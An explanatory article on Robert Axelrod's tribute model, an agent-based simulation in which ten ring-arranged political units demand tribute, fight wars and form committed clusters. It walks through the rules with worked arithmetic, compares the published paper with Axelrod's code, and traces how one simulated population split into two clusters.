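# Axelrod's tribute model: how coerced alliances can become new political actors

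## What problem was the model built to solve?

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wrote the tribute model in the early 1990s to find out how separate political units could combine into a larger one that acts as a political unit in its own right. The model is a computer simulation of ten units, like small states, arranged in a ring. Now and then one unit demands payment from another and threatens war if it isn't paid. Each payment and each war can change how much support the units give one another in later wars. Over time, groups form whose members strongly support each other, and Axelrod argued that these groups behave much as new states do.

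Axelrod first circulated the model in November 1993 in *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1993), a working paper of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. The paper was published in 1995 in *Artificial Societies*, a collection edited by Nigel Gilbert and Rosaria Conte. Axelrod reprinted it with a new preface in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), a book of seven of his papers. He also put the program online. According to *Tribute README* (1996), he wrote it in Pascal for the Macintosh. A run took 23 seconds on his machine, but making sense of the output could take days or weeks.

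### Where do the players come from?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An analyst takes the list of players as given, writes down the moves open to each and what each gets from every combination of moves, and then works out what players who pursue their own interests would do.

Axelrod (1995) argued in *Building New Political Actors* that political scientists had plenty of concepts for the rise of new political actors but no formal model that generated one. Formal models of politics generally took the number of actors as given. For example, one could model the American colonies as thirteen players bargaining over who pays for a war with Britain, or model the war as a game between Britain and the United States. Both might be good models, but neither explains how thirteen players became one, because the analyst sets the number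 of players before the game begins.

The complaint is somewhat too broad, because formal models of alliances did exist. Axelrod had worked on one himself. In a chapter of his 1997 book, he and several colleagues model how nine computer companies split into two camps over standards for the UNIX operating system. They used each firm's size and the intensity of its rivalries to work out which splits would be stable, meaning that no firm would gain by changing sides. But the nine firms are still the actors at the end, and neither camp ever acts as a group. Axelrod wanted a process that starts with small units and ends with a group that fights, makes demands and draws responses as a single party.

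Axelrod saw that biologists faced the same problem. A tree is a collection of cells so specialised and dependent on one another that we treat it as one individual. According to the biologist Leo Buss, whom Axelrod cites, research had tended to take such organisms for granted, and so had no rigorous theory of how they came about. In his 1997 preface, Axelrod wrote that he had been fascinated since at least college by how giving up autonomy had produced both multicellular life and the United States.

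Events made the question more urgent. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had just broken up, while western European states were building common institutions. Theories that treated the set of states as fixed could do little to explain these changes. Axelrod had been in Estonia in 1989 with a committee of American scientists that met with Soviet counterparts, and had accepted the quip that the Red Army would win any conflict between Estonia and Moscow. Within two years Estonia was independent. In his spring 1992 essay *Visions of a Sustainable World*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann described a world moving toward unity and fragmentation at once. Gell-Mann was a founder of the Santa Fe Institute, and Axelrod thanks him in the paper.

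There was also a practical motive, which is easy to miss in a paper about extortion. Part of Axelrod's funding came from Project 2050, which the Santa Fe Institute ran together with two other research organisations, Brookings and the World Resources Institute, to find out what a sustainable world would require by the middle of the next century. Among the main obstacles, as Axelrod saw it, was the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's name for what happens when many independent users each take too much from a shared resource because nobody can enforce the interest they have in common. A national government can limit fishing or pollution inside its borders. No comparable body existed for the oceans or the atmosphere. One major remedy, he wrote, is for the independent users to become parts of a larger political actor that can regulate them, so it would help to know how such actors arise.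 (He added in a footnote that the power to regulate does not guarantee its wise use. The Soviet state could have controlled the pollution from its factories and chose production instead.)

### Simulation from the bottom up

Axelrod chose agent-based simulation. The modeller writes a program containing agents, gives each one rules for how to act on what it knows about the others, lets them interact for a long time, and then studies the record. The agents can stand for fish, firms or nations. Axelrod called this a third way of doing science, alongside induction (finding patterns in data, as with opinion surveys) and deduction (proving consequences from axioms, as game theorists do). A simulation begins with explicit assumptions, as a deduction does, but it produces simulated data, which the modeller has to search for patterns as if the data came from the real world.

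Deducing a model's results works best when its agents are perfectly rational. Axelrod thought this convenience was the real reason rational-choice models were popular, since few scholars believed them realistic. His own ten agents follow rules of thumb, and every war changes their relations, which in turn changes who can threaten whom. Nobody is likely to solve such a system with pencil and paper, so Axelrod simulated it. The drawback is that a simulation shows only what happens in the runs that somebody made, and doesn't prove a theorem covering every case that satisfies the assumptions.

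The modeller hopes to see emergence, a large-scale pattern that arises from local interactions although no rule prescribes it. In traffic, for example, each driver only tries to keep a safe distance from the car in front. No driver intends a jam, yet one can form and move backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. Some theorists include surprise in the definition of emergence. Axelrod doubted that it belongs there, since surprise depends on the observer, and the tribute model does not need it. The model's candidate for emergence is an emergent actor, a group of the original units that behaves as a single actor although no rule requires it to.

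This purpose explains why the model is so simple. Axelrod followed the KISS principle, named after the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid", because a modeller who is surprised by a result needs to be able to understand everything that went into it. A simulator for training a supertanker's crew has to be accurate, but he argued that a model that explores a basic process should be judged by how fruitful it is. Even so, he admitted that the tribute model was the most complicated in his book and that it needed "a number of specific assumptions" to produce new actors.

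### Why extortion?

The units in Axelrod's model extort money from one another, although the worry about the commons might suggest a model of states that pool their powers by agreement. His preface also describes his interest as the "positive process" by which independent actors cooperate so well that they give up some independence. He chose coercion for a historical reason. He wrote that the founding of the United States was a clear example of a new actor emerging but hardly a typical one, and that more typically a core unit comes to dominate its neighbours. The Russian empire grew this way from a small territory around Moscow, and Rome and China grew by absorbing adjacent lands. Axelrod gives these examples a sentence or so each and no history, so they illustrate the process he had in mind but do little to establish that it was the usual one. Gell-Mann, who hoped for something better in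 future, had similarly observed that unity had often come through conquest.

Axelrod drew on the sociologist Charles Tilly for the model's mechanism. Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compared the rulers who built European states to men who run protection rackets. Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that governments often do the same, charging their subjects for protection from dangers that are imaginary or that result from the governments' own activities. He thought this fit European history far better than the idea of a social contract, a market in which willing customers buy protection, or a society whose shared norms produce its government.

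In rough outline, a lord goes to war with his rivals and takes the men, food and money he needs from the people he controls. To take them reliably, he has to buy off, disarm or destroy the other strong men in his territory. Collecting these resources leaves behind tax offices, courts, police forces and account keepers, which make the next war easier to pay for. Tilly borrowed some of the arithmetic from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line, and can extract 75 million in taxes for the purpose, he clears 25 million, a surplus Lane called tribute.

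Tilly's claim that nobody planned the outcome is the part of his argument that best suits a bottom-up model. In his account, rulers made war to check their competitors and enjoy the benefits of power, and they did not ordinarily foresee that national states would result. A simulation in which each unit pursues its own short-term advantage, without aiming to found anything, is therefore a reasonable way to explore his idea, though a poor way to confirm it. Tilly's essay itself also offers less confirmation than its reputation may suggest. He limited his claim to Europe over a few centuries and wrote that his argument came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

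Axelrod also left out much of Tilly's account. Tilly's monarchs razed castles and disbanded private armies, as Richelieu, the chief minister of France, began doing in the 1620s. In the tribute model, no actor disarms another and no territory changes hands. War reduces both sides' wealth, the model's only resource, which serves as both money and fighting strength. War can also shift commitments, but every unit remains a separate actor. Axelrod did this deliberately. If the strong could annex the weak, the model would produce bigger states by conquest, as an earlier simulation by Cusack and Stoll had, and there would be no separate units left whose relations could tie them into a group. Tilly also gave weight to popular resistance, which forced rulers to concede rights, courts and representative assemblies. A unit in Axelrod's model can fight instead of paying tribute, but it cannot win such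 concessions by doing so.

### The break with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Readers in 1993 knew Axelrod for a very different model, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which was the subject of his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. In this game, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Axelrod ran computer tournaments among strategies that other people submitted. A simple one called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, did very well. He concluded that reciprocity can sustain cooperation even among egoists, provided they expect to keep meeting.

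The tribute model replaces reciprocity with extortion. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can take advantage of the other by defecting, but the game has no move for demanding payment under threat of attack. Every interaction in the tribute model begins with such a demand, and the target loses wealth whether it pays or fights.

Power is also unequal in the tribute model, which produces this inequality as it runs. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, both players face the same payoffs, and a player who has done well for a hundred rounds has no more power over the other in the next. In the tribute model, richer units are stronger. A unit that collects tribute this year can make a more dangerous threat next year, so small early differences may grow, though a rich unit may also attract attackers.

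The last change is that more than two actors can take part in an interaction. Tournament entrants meet two at a time, even when there are dozens of them, but a war in the tribute model can draw in third parties on either side, according to their commitments. Without that, the model would have no basis for alliances. In the summer of 1995, Axelrod spoke about cooperation, at the United Nations' invitation, to nongovernmental representatives of the warring factions in the former Yugoslavia. They made the case for these changes by asking how a two-player game applied to their conflict, which had fifteen sides with unequal power. He wrote that he had no simple answers, though the tribute model was by then in print or close to it.

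Axelrod described neither model as a rational one. The units follow simple rules and rely on their past dealings with each other, because calculating the best move in such a complex setting would be virtually impossible.

### What an "existence proof" can claim

Axelrod calls his result an "existence proof", a term from mathematics. To prove that a kind of thing exists, it is enough to produce one example. A single black swan proves that black swans exist, though it doesn't show how common they are. Axelrod claims that simple local rules can generate a higher level of organisation from elementary actors, and he offers a set of rules that does so. If the example is good, it refutes the view that a group of units can come to act as one only through a founding agreement, a designer, or an authority already in place above them.

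The model does not show that real states arose in this way, or that most sets of rules, or even slightly different ones, would give the same result. Nor does it show that extortion is necessary, since some other process might produce the same result. Axelrod was clear about most of these limits. He did not claim that the model was "either realistic or very general", and he thought nobody would take its answers as accurate for the real world. He hoped it would supply concepts, and perhaps hypotheses that others could test against real data.

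An existence proof can still fail in two ways. First, the model may not produce what it was meant to produce. A cluster of mutually supportive units might be no more than an alliance, so Axelrod had to state in advance what would count as a new political actor: control over its members, collective action, and recognition by outsiders. He suspected that these criteria might prove as valuable as the model. Second, the rules may already assume the result. The model relies heavily on the assumption that when one unit pays tribute to another, each becomes more committed to the other. The runs can therefore show what happens among units that grow loyal to those who extort from them, but they are not evidence that states or people do grow loyal this way.

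## What happens in one year of the model?

Tribute builds loyalty by assumption in these runs, so the exact rules for how it does so matter. Most of the rules are simple arithmetic. Axelrod (1995) explained them in a few pages of prose in *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, the online manuscript of his paper. His source code, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, settles most of the points that the prose leaves open.

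The model's ten elementary actors form a ring, so each has two neighbours. Axelrod used few actors and a simple geography to keep the output manageable. Each actor starts with a random amount of wealth between 300 and 500. He called all the model's numbers, including these, "somewhat arbitrary".

Time passes in years. Three times a year, the program picks an actor at random and gives it a chance to demand tribute from another. The idea is that ambitious leaders and potential disputes turn up by chance. Axelrod's prose leaves it unclear whether one actor can have two turns in the same year. In the program it can, since each draw is from all ten, and this happens in 28% of years. Any particular actor goes without a turn in about 73% of years. After the third turn comes a "harvest", which adds 20 to everyone's wealth. A typical run lasts 1,000 years, so an actor that started with 400 and had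 no dealings with anyone would end with 20,400. (The program keeps a running tally of this figure for each actor.)

Each turn goes as follows:

1. The active actor looks at every actor it can reach and works out how strong each side would be in a war.
2. It demands tribute from the most attractive target, or does nothing if every possible target has at least as strong a side as its own.
3. The target works out whether paying or fighting would cost it less.
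4. If the target pays, wealth moves to the demander. If it refuses, there is a war and both sides lose wealth.
5. The actors that took part become more committed or less committed to one another.

### A dispute between two actors

Suppose first that nobody has allies, as is true when a run begins. The demander wants a target that is weak enough to give in, or at least to do little damage if it fights, but that also has something worth taking. Axelrod combined these aims by having the demander pick the target with the highest product of two numbers:

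vulnerability × possible payment

A target's vulnerability is the active actor's wealth minus the target's, divided by the active actor's wealth. If the active actor has 400 and the target has 300, the vulnerability is (400 − 300)/400 = 0.25. The possible payment is 250, or everything the target has if that is less. Multiplying vulnerability by possible payment gives 0.25 × 250 = 62.5. If no target is poorer than the active actor, no product is positive and the actor makes no demand.

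The target fights if fighting would cost it less than paying, and otherwise it pays. When it pays, the tribute goes straight to the demander and no wealth disappears.

In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth. This is a simple version of the attrition rule in F. W. Lanchester's 1916 book on aircraft in warfare, under which the damage a force does depends on its own strength. In Axelrod's example, an actor with a wealth of 400 fights one with 300. The richer actor loses 75, a quarter of 300, and ends with 325. The poorer actor loses 100, a quarter of 400, and ends with 200.

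The stronger side has also lost wealth, but its lead has grown from 100 to 125. A fight always widens the gap between the two actors by a quarter and destroys a quarter of their combined wealth. Early wars are very expensive for the population as a whole. A fight between two actors with about 400 each destroys about 200, as much as all ten actors gain from a year's harvest.

Wars are also expensive for whoever starts them, because the winner takes nothing. A demander gains directly only from tribute, and it must fight if the target refuses. Axelrod justified this rule by assuming that a demander needs to protect its reputation for carrying out threats. But the model doesn't track reputations, and the program doesn't allow a demander to back down.

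The two sides also can't haggle, because the demand is always for 250, or for everything the target has if it has less. In an example from one of Axelrod's footnotes, an actor with 500 makes a demand of a neighbour with 400. The neighbour would lose 125 by fighting and 250 by paying, so it fights, and the demander loses 100 and gets nothing. A demand for 100 would have left both sides wealthier than the war did, since the target would have lost only 100 and the demander would have gained 100. Many of the model's wars happen only because the demander can't ask for less. Axelrod admitted that the fixed demand was arbitrary and said it spared the actors from having to calculate how much to ask for.

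### Who else joins the war?

Other actors can join a fight through their commitments. An actor's commitment to another is the percentage of its wealth, from 0 to 100, that it will put into the other's fights. Every actor is 100% committed to itself, and at the start of a standard run, no actor has any commitment to another. Commitment appears as "loyalty" in the program. According to the log at the top of the code, Axelrod added it in version 3.0, which he began in January 1993, three months after starting the first version.

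When a demander confronts a target, each of the remaining actors joins the side to which it is more committed, or stays neutral if it is equally committed to both. The choice doesn't depend on whether that side is likely to win, or on whether joining the war is worth what the actor would lose. An actor with 1,000 units that joins the target with a 20% commitment contributes 200 units to the defence and keeps the other 800 out of the war.

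The strength of each side is then the demander's or target's own wealth, plus each ally's wealth multiplied by its commitment. Write A for the strength of the demander's side, B for the strength of the target's side, and W for the target's own wealth. The full rules are:

- vulnerability = (A − B) / A
- cost of paying = the smaller of 250 and W
- cost of fighting = 0.25 × A × (W / B), or W if that is less

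The last line follows from how each side divides its losses. The attackers do damage equal to a quarter of their strength, and the defenders split it in proportion to the strength each contributed. If the target supplies three quarters of the defending strength, it suffers three quarters of the damage. The attackers divide their losses in the same way.

The target considers only its own losses and ignores what its allies will suffer, so an ally's partial commitment can lead the target to fight when it would otherwise have paid. Suppose a demander with 1,200 confronts a target with 600, whose only possible ally has 1,000. If the ally has no commitment to the target, the target would lose 300 by fighting, so it pays the 250 demanded. At 10% commitment, it would lose 257 and still pays. At 20%, the defending side has a strength of 800 and the target's share of the damage falls to 225, so it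 fights. The ally loses 75, although it had no say in the decision. The target would also fight at 30, 40 or 50%. From 60% upward, the defending side is at least as strong as the attacker, so the attacker makes no demand.

Every actor knows the others' wealth and commitments, so the demander and the target both foresee exactly who would join a fight and how much wealth they would contribute. Axelrod conceded in a footnote that this assumption is generous. Governments can usually estimate one another's wealth roughly, but commitments are harder to predict.

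Axelrod wanted the wars to resemble land combat, so his contiguity rule requires the members of a side to form an unbroken stretch of the ring. Neighbours can always confront each other, but actor 5 can make a demand of actor 8 only if actors 6 and 7, who stand between them, join 5. Both must therefore be more committed to 5 than to 8. Likewise, actor 10 can help defend 8 only if actor 9 does too.

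An ally on the far side of the target therefore usually can't help. If 5 attacks 4, then 4 stands between 5 and 3, so 3 can join 5 only if every actor along the long way round the ring joins too, however committed 3 is to 5. But an actor whose neighbours are committed to it can reach past them to targets it could not otherwise threaten, and the neighbours add to its strength.

### What changes a commitment?

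Axelrod gives four rules. One actor's commitment to another rises by 10 percentage points when:

- it pays the other tribute ("subservience")
- it receives tribute from the other ("protection")
- the two fight on the same side ("friendship")

It falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides ("hostility"). It can't rise above 100 or fall below 0.

Axelrod gives a short real-world reason for each rule. An actor that pays tribute is probably partly under the receiver's control, and may have to help the receiver next time. His example is the many Latin American states that took part in the Second World War after Pearl Harbor, though this illustrates following a patron more than paying under threat. The receiver protects the payer because it wants to keep the revenue coming. The United States and South Korea illustrate the bond between states that have fought together, and Germany and France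 after the First World War illustrate the hostility between states that have fought each other. Axelrod also cites evidence for the friendship and hostility rules, from an article he wrote with D. S. Bennett, but none for the two tribute rules, which are more surprising.

Every event changes two actors' commitments to each other by the same amount, and all pairs start at zero in a standard run, so the two commitments are always equal. The commitments among all ten actors can therefore be recorded as 45 numbers, one for each pair. A war changes the number for every pair of actors that took part, including allies who had no dealings with each other before. For example, if six actors fight the other four, 21 pairs become more committed to each other and 24 become less committed, except where a commitment is already at its limit.

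The size of an event doesn't affect how much commitment changes. An actor that hands over its last 20 units creates as much commitment as one that pays 250, and an ally that risks a tenth of its wealth gains as much commitment from its partners as one that risks everything. Commitments also don't fade with time, so a link from year 40 will still be there in year 900 if the two actors have no further dealings.

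Two actors who are committed to each other can still extort each other. The demander chooses a target based on strength and possible payment, regardless of its own commitment to the target. The target defends itself with all its wealth, however committed it is to the demander. Commitment only affects what an actor does in other actors' disputes. An actor can therefore repeatedly collect tribute from its most committed supporters, and each payment raises the commitment between them until it reaches 100%.

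### One year in numbers

In an invented example of how the rules work together, actor 5 has 640 units, and its neighbours, actors 4 and 6, have 100 and 300. Actor 3, on the far side of 4, has 600. The only commitment is between 4 and 5, at 10%, because 4 once paid tribute to 5.

Actor 5 gets the first turn of the year. It can reach its two neighbours, and also actor 3, because actor 4 would join it. Actor 4 would contribute 10% of its 100 units, which would raise the attacking strength from 640 to 650.

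| Possible target | Attacking strength | Defending strength | Vulnerability | Possible payment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 3 | 650 | 600 | 0.08 | 250 | 19 |
| Actor 4 | 640 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 | 84 |
| Actor 6 | 650 | 300 | 0.54 | 250 | 135 |

Actor 5 therefore demands tribute from 6. Actor 6 would lose the full 250 by paying but only a quarter of 650, or 162.5, by fighting, so it fights and is left with 137.5. The attackers lose 75 between them. Actor 5 bears almost all of this loss and drops to about 566, while 4 loses little more than 1 unit. Since 4 and 5 fought on the same side, their commitment to each other rises to 20%. Their commitment to 6 would have fallen, but it was already zero.

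The second turn goes to an actor on the other side of the ring whose neighbours are both richer than it is, so nothing happens. The third goes to actor 5 again, and actor 6 is again the best target. This time the attackers have a strength of about 586, a quarter of which is more than the 137.5 units actor 6 has left, so actor 6 would lose everything whether it fought or paid. A target fights only if it would lose less by fighting than by paying, so actor 6 pays all 137.5 units, and 5 and 6 become 10% committed to each other.

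Then comes the harvest. Actor 5 ends the year with about 724, actor 4 with 119 and actor 6 with 20.

### When does a target pay?

The example suggests that targets don't give in easily. Under the formulas, whether a target gives in depends only on its own wealth and the strength ratio, A/B, which is the strength of the demander's side divided by that of the target's side. This ratio is always above 1 because actors make demands only when their side is stronger.

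Before the cap, fighting costs the target a quarter of its wealth multiplied by the strength ratio. A target with at least 250 would lose 250 by paying, so it pays when its wealth times the ratio is at least 1,000. A target with less than 250 would lose everything by paying, so it pays only when fighting would also cost it everything, which requires a ratio of at least 4.

| Strength ratio | The target pays if its own wealth is at least |
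|---|---|
| barely above 1 | about 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 800 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 333 |
| 4 or more | any amount |

A target with 1,000 or more thus always pays, even when the two sides are almost equal, because the tribute stops at 250 while the damage of war keeps growing with the target's wealth. An actor with 5,000 units, for example, pays 250 to avoid losing at least 1,250. Every war in the standard model therefore starts with a demand on an actor that has less than 1,000, although much richer actors may fight in it as the demander or as allies.

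The table also shows the limits on war losses. The target always pays at a ratio of 4 or more, so wars happen only when the ratio is below 4. In a war, the target loses more than a quarter of its wealth but never all of it, and the demander always loses less than a quarter. Only tribute can reduce an actor's wealth to zero, and the next harvest then gives it 20 units.

A target without allies pays only if a quarter of the attacking strength is at least 250, or at least the target's whole wealth if that is smaller. At the start of a run, every actor has between 300 and 500, so any target would have to pay the full 250, but a quarter of the attacking strength is at most 125. The first demand of a standard run therefore always ends in a fight. So does the second, because one fight can't bring any actor below 175. The earliest possible payment is on the third turn of the first year, and only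 if the payer fought in both earlier wars, whether as demander or as target.

Payments of the full 250 come much later. They require an attacking strength of at least 1,000, and an actor that began with the maximum of 500 would need 25 harvests to reach this on its own, assuming it never fought or collected tribute. Until then, demanders can collect tribute only by weakening targets through war. In Axelrod's example, the actor that began with 400 has 325 after the first fight, and its opponent has 200. If it keeps making demands, with no harvests in between, the opponent refuses twice more and is left with 50. On the fourth demand the opponent pays all 50, but by then the demander has lost about 155 units in three wars.

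The demander's rule makes this worse, because the demander chooses a target without considering whether it would rather fight. Suppose an actor with 400 units has neighbours with 200 and 100. The poorer neighbour would hand over its 100 units, since fighting would cost it just as much, while the richer one would fight. But the products are 100 for the richer neighbour and 75 for the poorer, so the demander chooses the richer, loses 50 in the war and collects nothing. For any demander with up to 500 units, the most attractive lone target has half the demander's wealth, and a lone target that rich always refuses. Axelrod says that the rules can make a wealthy actor "overconfident" early on, but that the problem disappears once actors have more than 1,000 units, because fighting such a demander costs more than the tribute.

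These thresholds also determine how commitments begin. An actor joins a war only if it is more committed to one side than to the other. When all commitments are zero, every war is a fight between two actors, which can't create a commitment. So the first commitment in any standard run has to come from a payment of tribute. After that, friendship can spread commitments and strengthen them.

That first payment may depend on how the model breaks ties. When an actor with less than 250 units pays, fighting would also have taken everything it has, and the standard rule breaks the tie in favour of paying. The program contains another reply rule that is identical except that it breaks ties in favour of fighting. Under that rule, nobody would pay tribute, and no commitment could form, until some actor had more than 1,000 units. There would probably be more early wars and alliances would start later,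 but we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the run would end differently.

### Do the paper and the program agree?

On the whole they do. Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, a physics thesis from Yachay Tech in Ecuador, wrote the published rules out as equations before programming the model afresh. His formulas for the demand, the reply and each ally's share of the losses match those in Axelrod's code. (His prose does contain a slip, since he writes that the stronger side suffers more in a fight, while his equations correctly give the larger loss to the weaker side.)

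The most serious discrepancy is that Axelrod's online manuscript defines the target's possible payment as the "maximum" of its wealth and 250, while the program takes the minimum and the printed book has "the lesser of its wealth and the full tribute of 250". The manuscript is wrong, and a model programmed from it would behave strangely. A demander with 1,000 units, choosing between a neighbour with 400 and a neighbour with 20, would target the one with 20 because the formula would treat it as able to pay 250.

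A footnote on fights contains another slip, in both the manuscript and the book. Axelrod imagines an actor with 400 fighting one with 50. The richer actor could do 100 units of damage, but the poorer has only half that to lose. He therefore says that both sides suffer half the usual damage, and writes the richer actor's loss as 0.25 × 0.50 × 50 = 12.5. Under this rule, the loss should be 6.25. The program gives 12.5 because it limits each side's losses to what that side has, but doesn't reduce the other side's losses to match.

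This makes no difference to the results. The richer actor in the footnote is eight times as strong as the poorer, and a target that much weaker always pays tribute. The war Axelrod describes can't happen under the model's standard rules, and neither can any other war in which the limit on losses would apply.

The constants in the posted program are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the work. Axelrod explains in his notes that the user sets up a run by changing the values at the top of the code. The posted file has the values from some later experiment, with ten populations of 100 years each (a population is a separate run with its own starting wealths and order of events). The main results in the paper come from five populations of 1,000 years each.

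The file on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site also starts actors 3 and 5 with a 10% commitment to each other, whereas the standard model starts every pair at zero. This link has no effect at first, because actor 4 stands between them and has no commitment to either. But once 4 has paid tribute to 5, for instance, all three can fight together against actor 6. In a standard run, that payment alone would let only 4 and 5 fight together.

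To run the standard model, the user must set the number of years to 1,000 and the starting commitments to zero. Unless the user also enters an old random seed, the program takes a new one from the computer's clock, and the histories will differ from the five that Axelrod described.

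## How do separate actors become committed clusters?

In a standard run, the first commitment must come from a tribute payment. Axelrod uses the early history of actor 5 in population 1, the first of his five long runs, to show what can follow.

In year 9, actor 5 made its first demand, on its neighbour, actor 4. Fighting would cost actor 4 less than paying, so the two fought, and actor 4 lost more because it was weaker. In year 10, actor 5 got another turn and repeated the demand. This time actor 4 paid, and the two became 10% committed to each other.

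The payment must have been small. Actor 5 began with at most 500 units and had received nine harvests of 20, so it had no more than 680. Assuming it had no allies yet, it could get tribute only from a target with a quarter of its wealth or less. So actor 4 gave up everything it had, which was at most 170 units.

In year 11, actor 5 used its new supporter, actor 4, to reach actor 3 on the far side of 4. Actor 4 sided with 5 because it was 10% committed to 5 and had no commitment to 3. Its support gave 5 access to another target but can't have added much strength. If 4 had received only one harvest since paying, it had 20 units, and its commitment put 2 of them at 5's disposal. Actor 3 also paid and became 10% committed to 5.

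In year 14, actor 5 demanded tribute from 2, the next actor along the ring, with both 3 and 4 on its side. Actor 2 refused, so the three fought it together, and each became 10 points more committed to the other two. Actors 3 and 4 had had no commitment to each other when 5 targeted 3 three years earlier. Paying tribute had committed each of them separately to 5, and fighting on 5's side then committed them to each other.

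### How one population split in two

Axelrod defines a cluster as a set of actors who are all highly committed to one another, at about 50% or more, so a trio with low commitments is still far from being one. To show how clusters form, his 1997 book lists all the commitments in population 2 at year 25 and again at year 50.

In year 25, only 9 of the 45 pairs had any commitment. Six were pairs of neighbours, and the actors in the other three were two or three places apart. Axelrod calls this a proximity pattern and says it was typically the first to appear. Actors 3, 4 and 5 formed a weak chain, with 20% commitment between 3 and 4 and 30% between 4 and 5. On the other side of the ring, scattered links connected some of actors 8, 9, 10, 1 and 2. Only the link between 8 and 9 had reached 50%, and actors 6 and 7 had no commitments at all. Anyone predicting the later clusters from these commitments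 would probably have guessed that 3, 4 and 5 would end up together.

By year 50, actors 4, 5, 6 and 7 were in one cluster, and the other six, running round the ring from 8 to 3, were in another. All 21 pairs within the clusters had commitments of at least 60%, and 17 of them had reached 100%. The 24 pairs between clusters had commitments of zero.

Axelrod also lists every war and payment involving actor 5 between these dates. There were 14 wars and six payments, all between years 30 and 48. Adding them up gives actor 5's commitments, in percent, at the end of each year or period:

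| Year | What happened to actor 5 | To 4 | To 6 | To 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Starting point | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 and 4 attack it; it pays tribute to 6 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 32 | It defends 4 against 3; then 4 attacks it and 6 defends it | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 33 | It helps 4 attack 3 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 34 | It collects tribute from 7 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 35 | With 6 and 7, it fights 3 and 4 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
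| 36 | It defends 4 against 3, and 7 against 8 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 37–38 | It pays 6; it defends 7 twice | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 41 | It defends 7 again | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| 42 | It pays 6; it collects from 4 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| 44 | It collects from 7 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| 46–48 | Four wars involve all ten actors | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Early on, alliances changed from one fight to the next. In year 32, actor 5 defended 4 against an attack by 3. Later that year, 4 attacked 5 with 3's help. From year 30 to year 36, actors 4 and 5 fought on the same side three times and on opposite sides three times, which left their commitment at 30%, where it had started.

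Meanwhile, tribute was linking actor 5 to the actors on its other side. Actor 5 paid actor 6 in year 30 and collected from actor 7, just beyond 6, in year 34. When 5 demanded tribute from 4 in year 35 and 4 refused, these links brought 6 and 7 into the war on 5's side, while 3 defended 4. The war increased the commitments among 5, 6 and 7 and reduced the commitment between 5 and 4.

The next year, actor 8 attacked 7 with the support of 9, 10, 1 and 2, and actors 5 and 6 defended 7. These groups fought three more wars by year 41, with actor 3 now among the attackers. Actor 4 was 30% committed to 5 but stayed out of all four wars, because only its commitments to the demander (8 or 2) and the target (7) mattered.

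By year 46, actor 4 had joined too, on 7's side against 8. Under the rules, it must by then have been more committed to 7 than to 8, most likely because it had paid tribute to 7. That payment wouldn't appear in a list of actor 5's own dealings. Actor 3, which actor 2 had aided in years 33 and 36, had fought alongside 2 and 8 since year 38. Actors 3 and 4 were therefore on opposite sides, and the wars of years 46 to 48 would have been more than enough to erase the old link between them.

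The published record has a few small errors, none of which affects which actors ended up in the same cluster. Axelrod writes that all ten actors were fighting by year 45, but the first such war in his list comes in year 46. For the first war of year 36, the list shows actor 5 becoming more committed to actor 7, although it also shows that 5's partner in that war was 4. The listed events raise the commitment between 4 and 5 to only 80% by year 48, but the figures for year 50 show 100%.

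### Why the split hardened

A payment changes the commitment of only one pair. If m actors fight n actors, the number of pairs on the same side, whose commitment rises, is

m(m − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)/2

and the number of opposed pairs, whose commitment falls, is m × n. The war of year 35, with three actors against two, raised 4 pairs and lowered 6. When six attacked three in year 38, 18 pairs rose and 18 fell. Each of the later wars of all ten actors, six against four, could create as much commitment as 21 payments.

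Although these counts are roughly balanced, wars create far more commitment than they destroy because commitment can't fall below zero. Most opposed pairs have little or no commitment to lose, while pairs on the same side keep gaining it until they reach 100%. Between years 25 and 50, the average commitment across all 45 pairs in population 2 rose from about 5% to 44%.

Much of the growth in commitment between two actors can come from other actors' disputes. Actors 1 and 3, for example, had no commitment to each other in year 25 and were 70% committed in year 50. They fought on the same side in seven wars between years 38 and 48, which is enough to account for the whole increase. Actor 1 was neither the demander nor the target in any of those wars.

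Commitment then affects the next war in two ways. First, it determines which side an actor takes. An actor joins the side it is more committed to, however small the difference. If it is 10% committed to the target and 0% to the demander, it joins the target, just as it would at 100%. One payment or one shared war can therefore settle which side an actor takes next time, and taking that side widens the difference. Second, commitment determines how much wealth the actor contributes. This amount grows gradually, so the sides became predictable long before allies were risking much for one another. Actor 5 defended 7 with 20% of its wealth in year 36, and joined 7's attack on 3 with 90% in year 48.

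A pair needs five shared events to go from zero to the 50% threshold, and ten to reach 100%. With up to three disputes a year, two groups that fought each other at every opportunity could cross the threshold in their second year.

Leaving a cluster is harder than joining one, because commitments don't fade over time and fall only when actors fight on opposite sides. A pair at 100% commitment would have to fight on opposite sides six times to fall below the threshold.

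Wars between finished clusters can't break them up either. A cluster can weaken only if its own members fight one another. In population 2, each cluster occupied an unbroken stretch of the ring, and its members had no commitments outside it. If any member of one cluster made a demand on any member of the other, all ten actors would therefore join in on the same sides as before. A payment to the other cluster would create a commitment of 10%, but this would be too weak to change which side the payer took, given its much stronger commitments within its own cluster, and the next war between the clusters would remove it.

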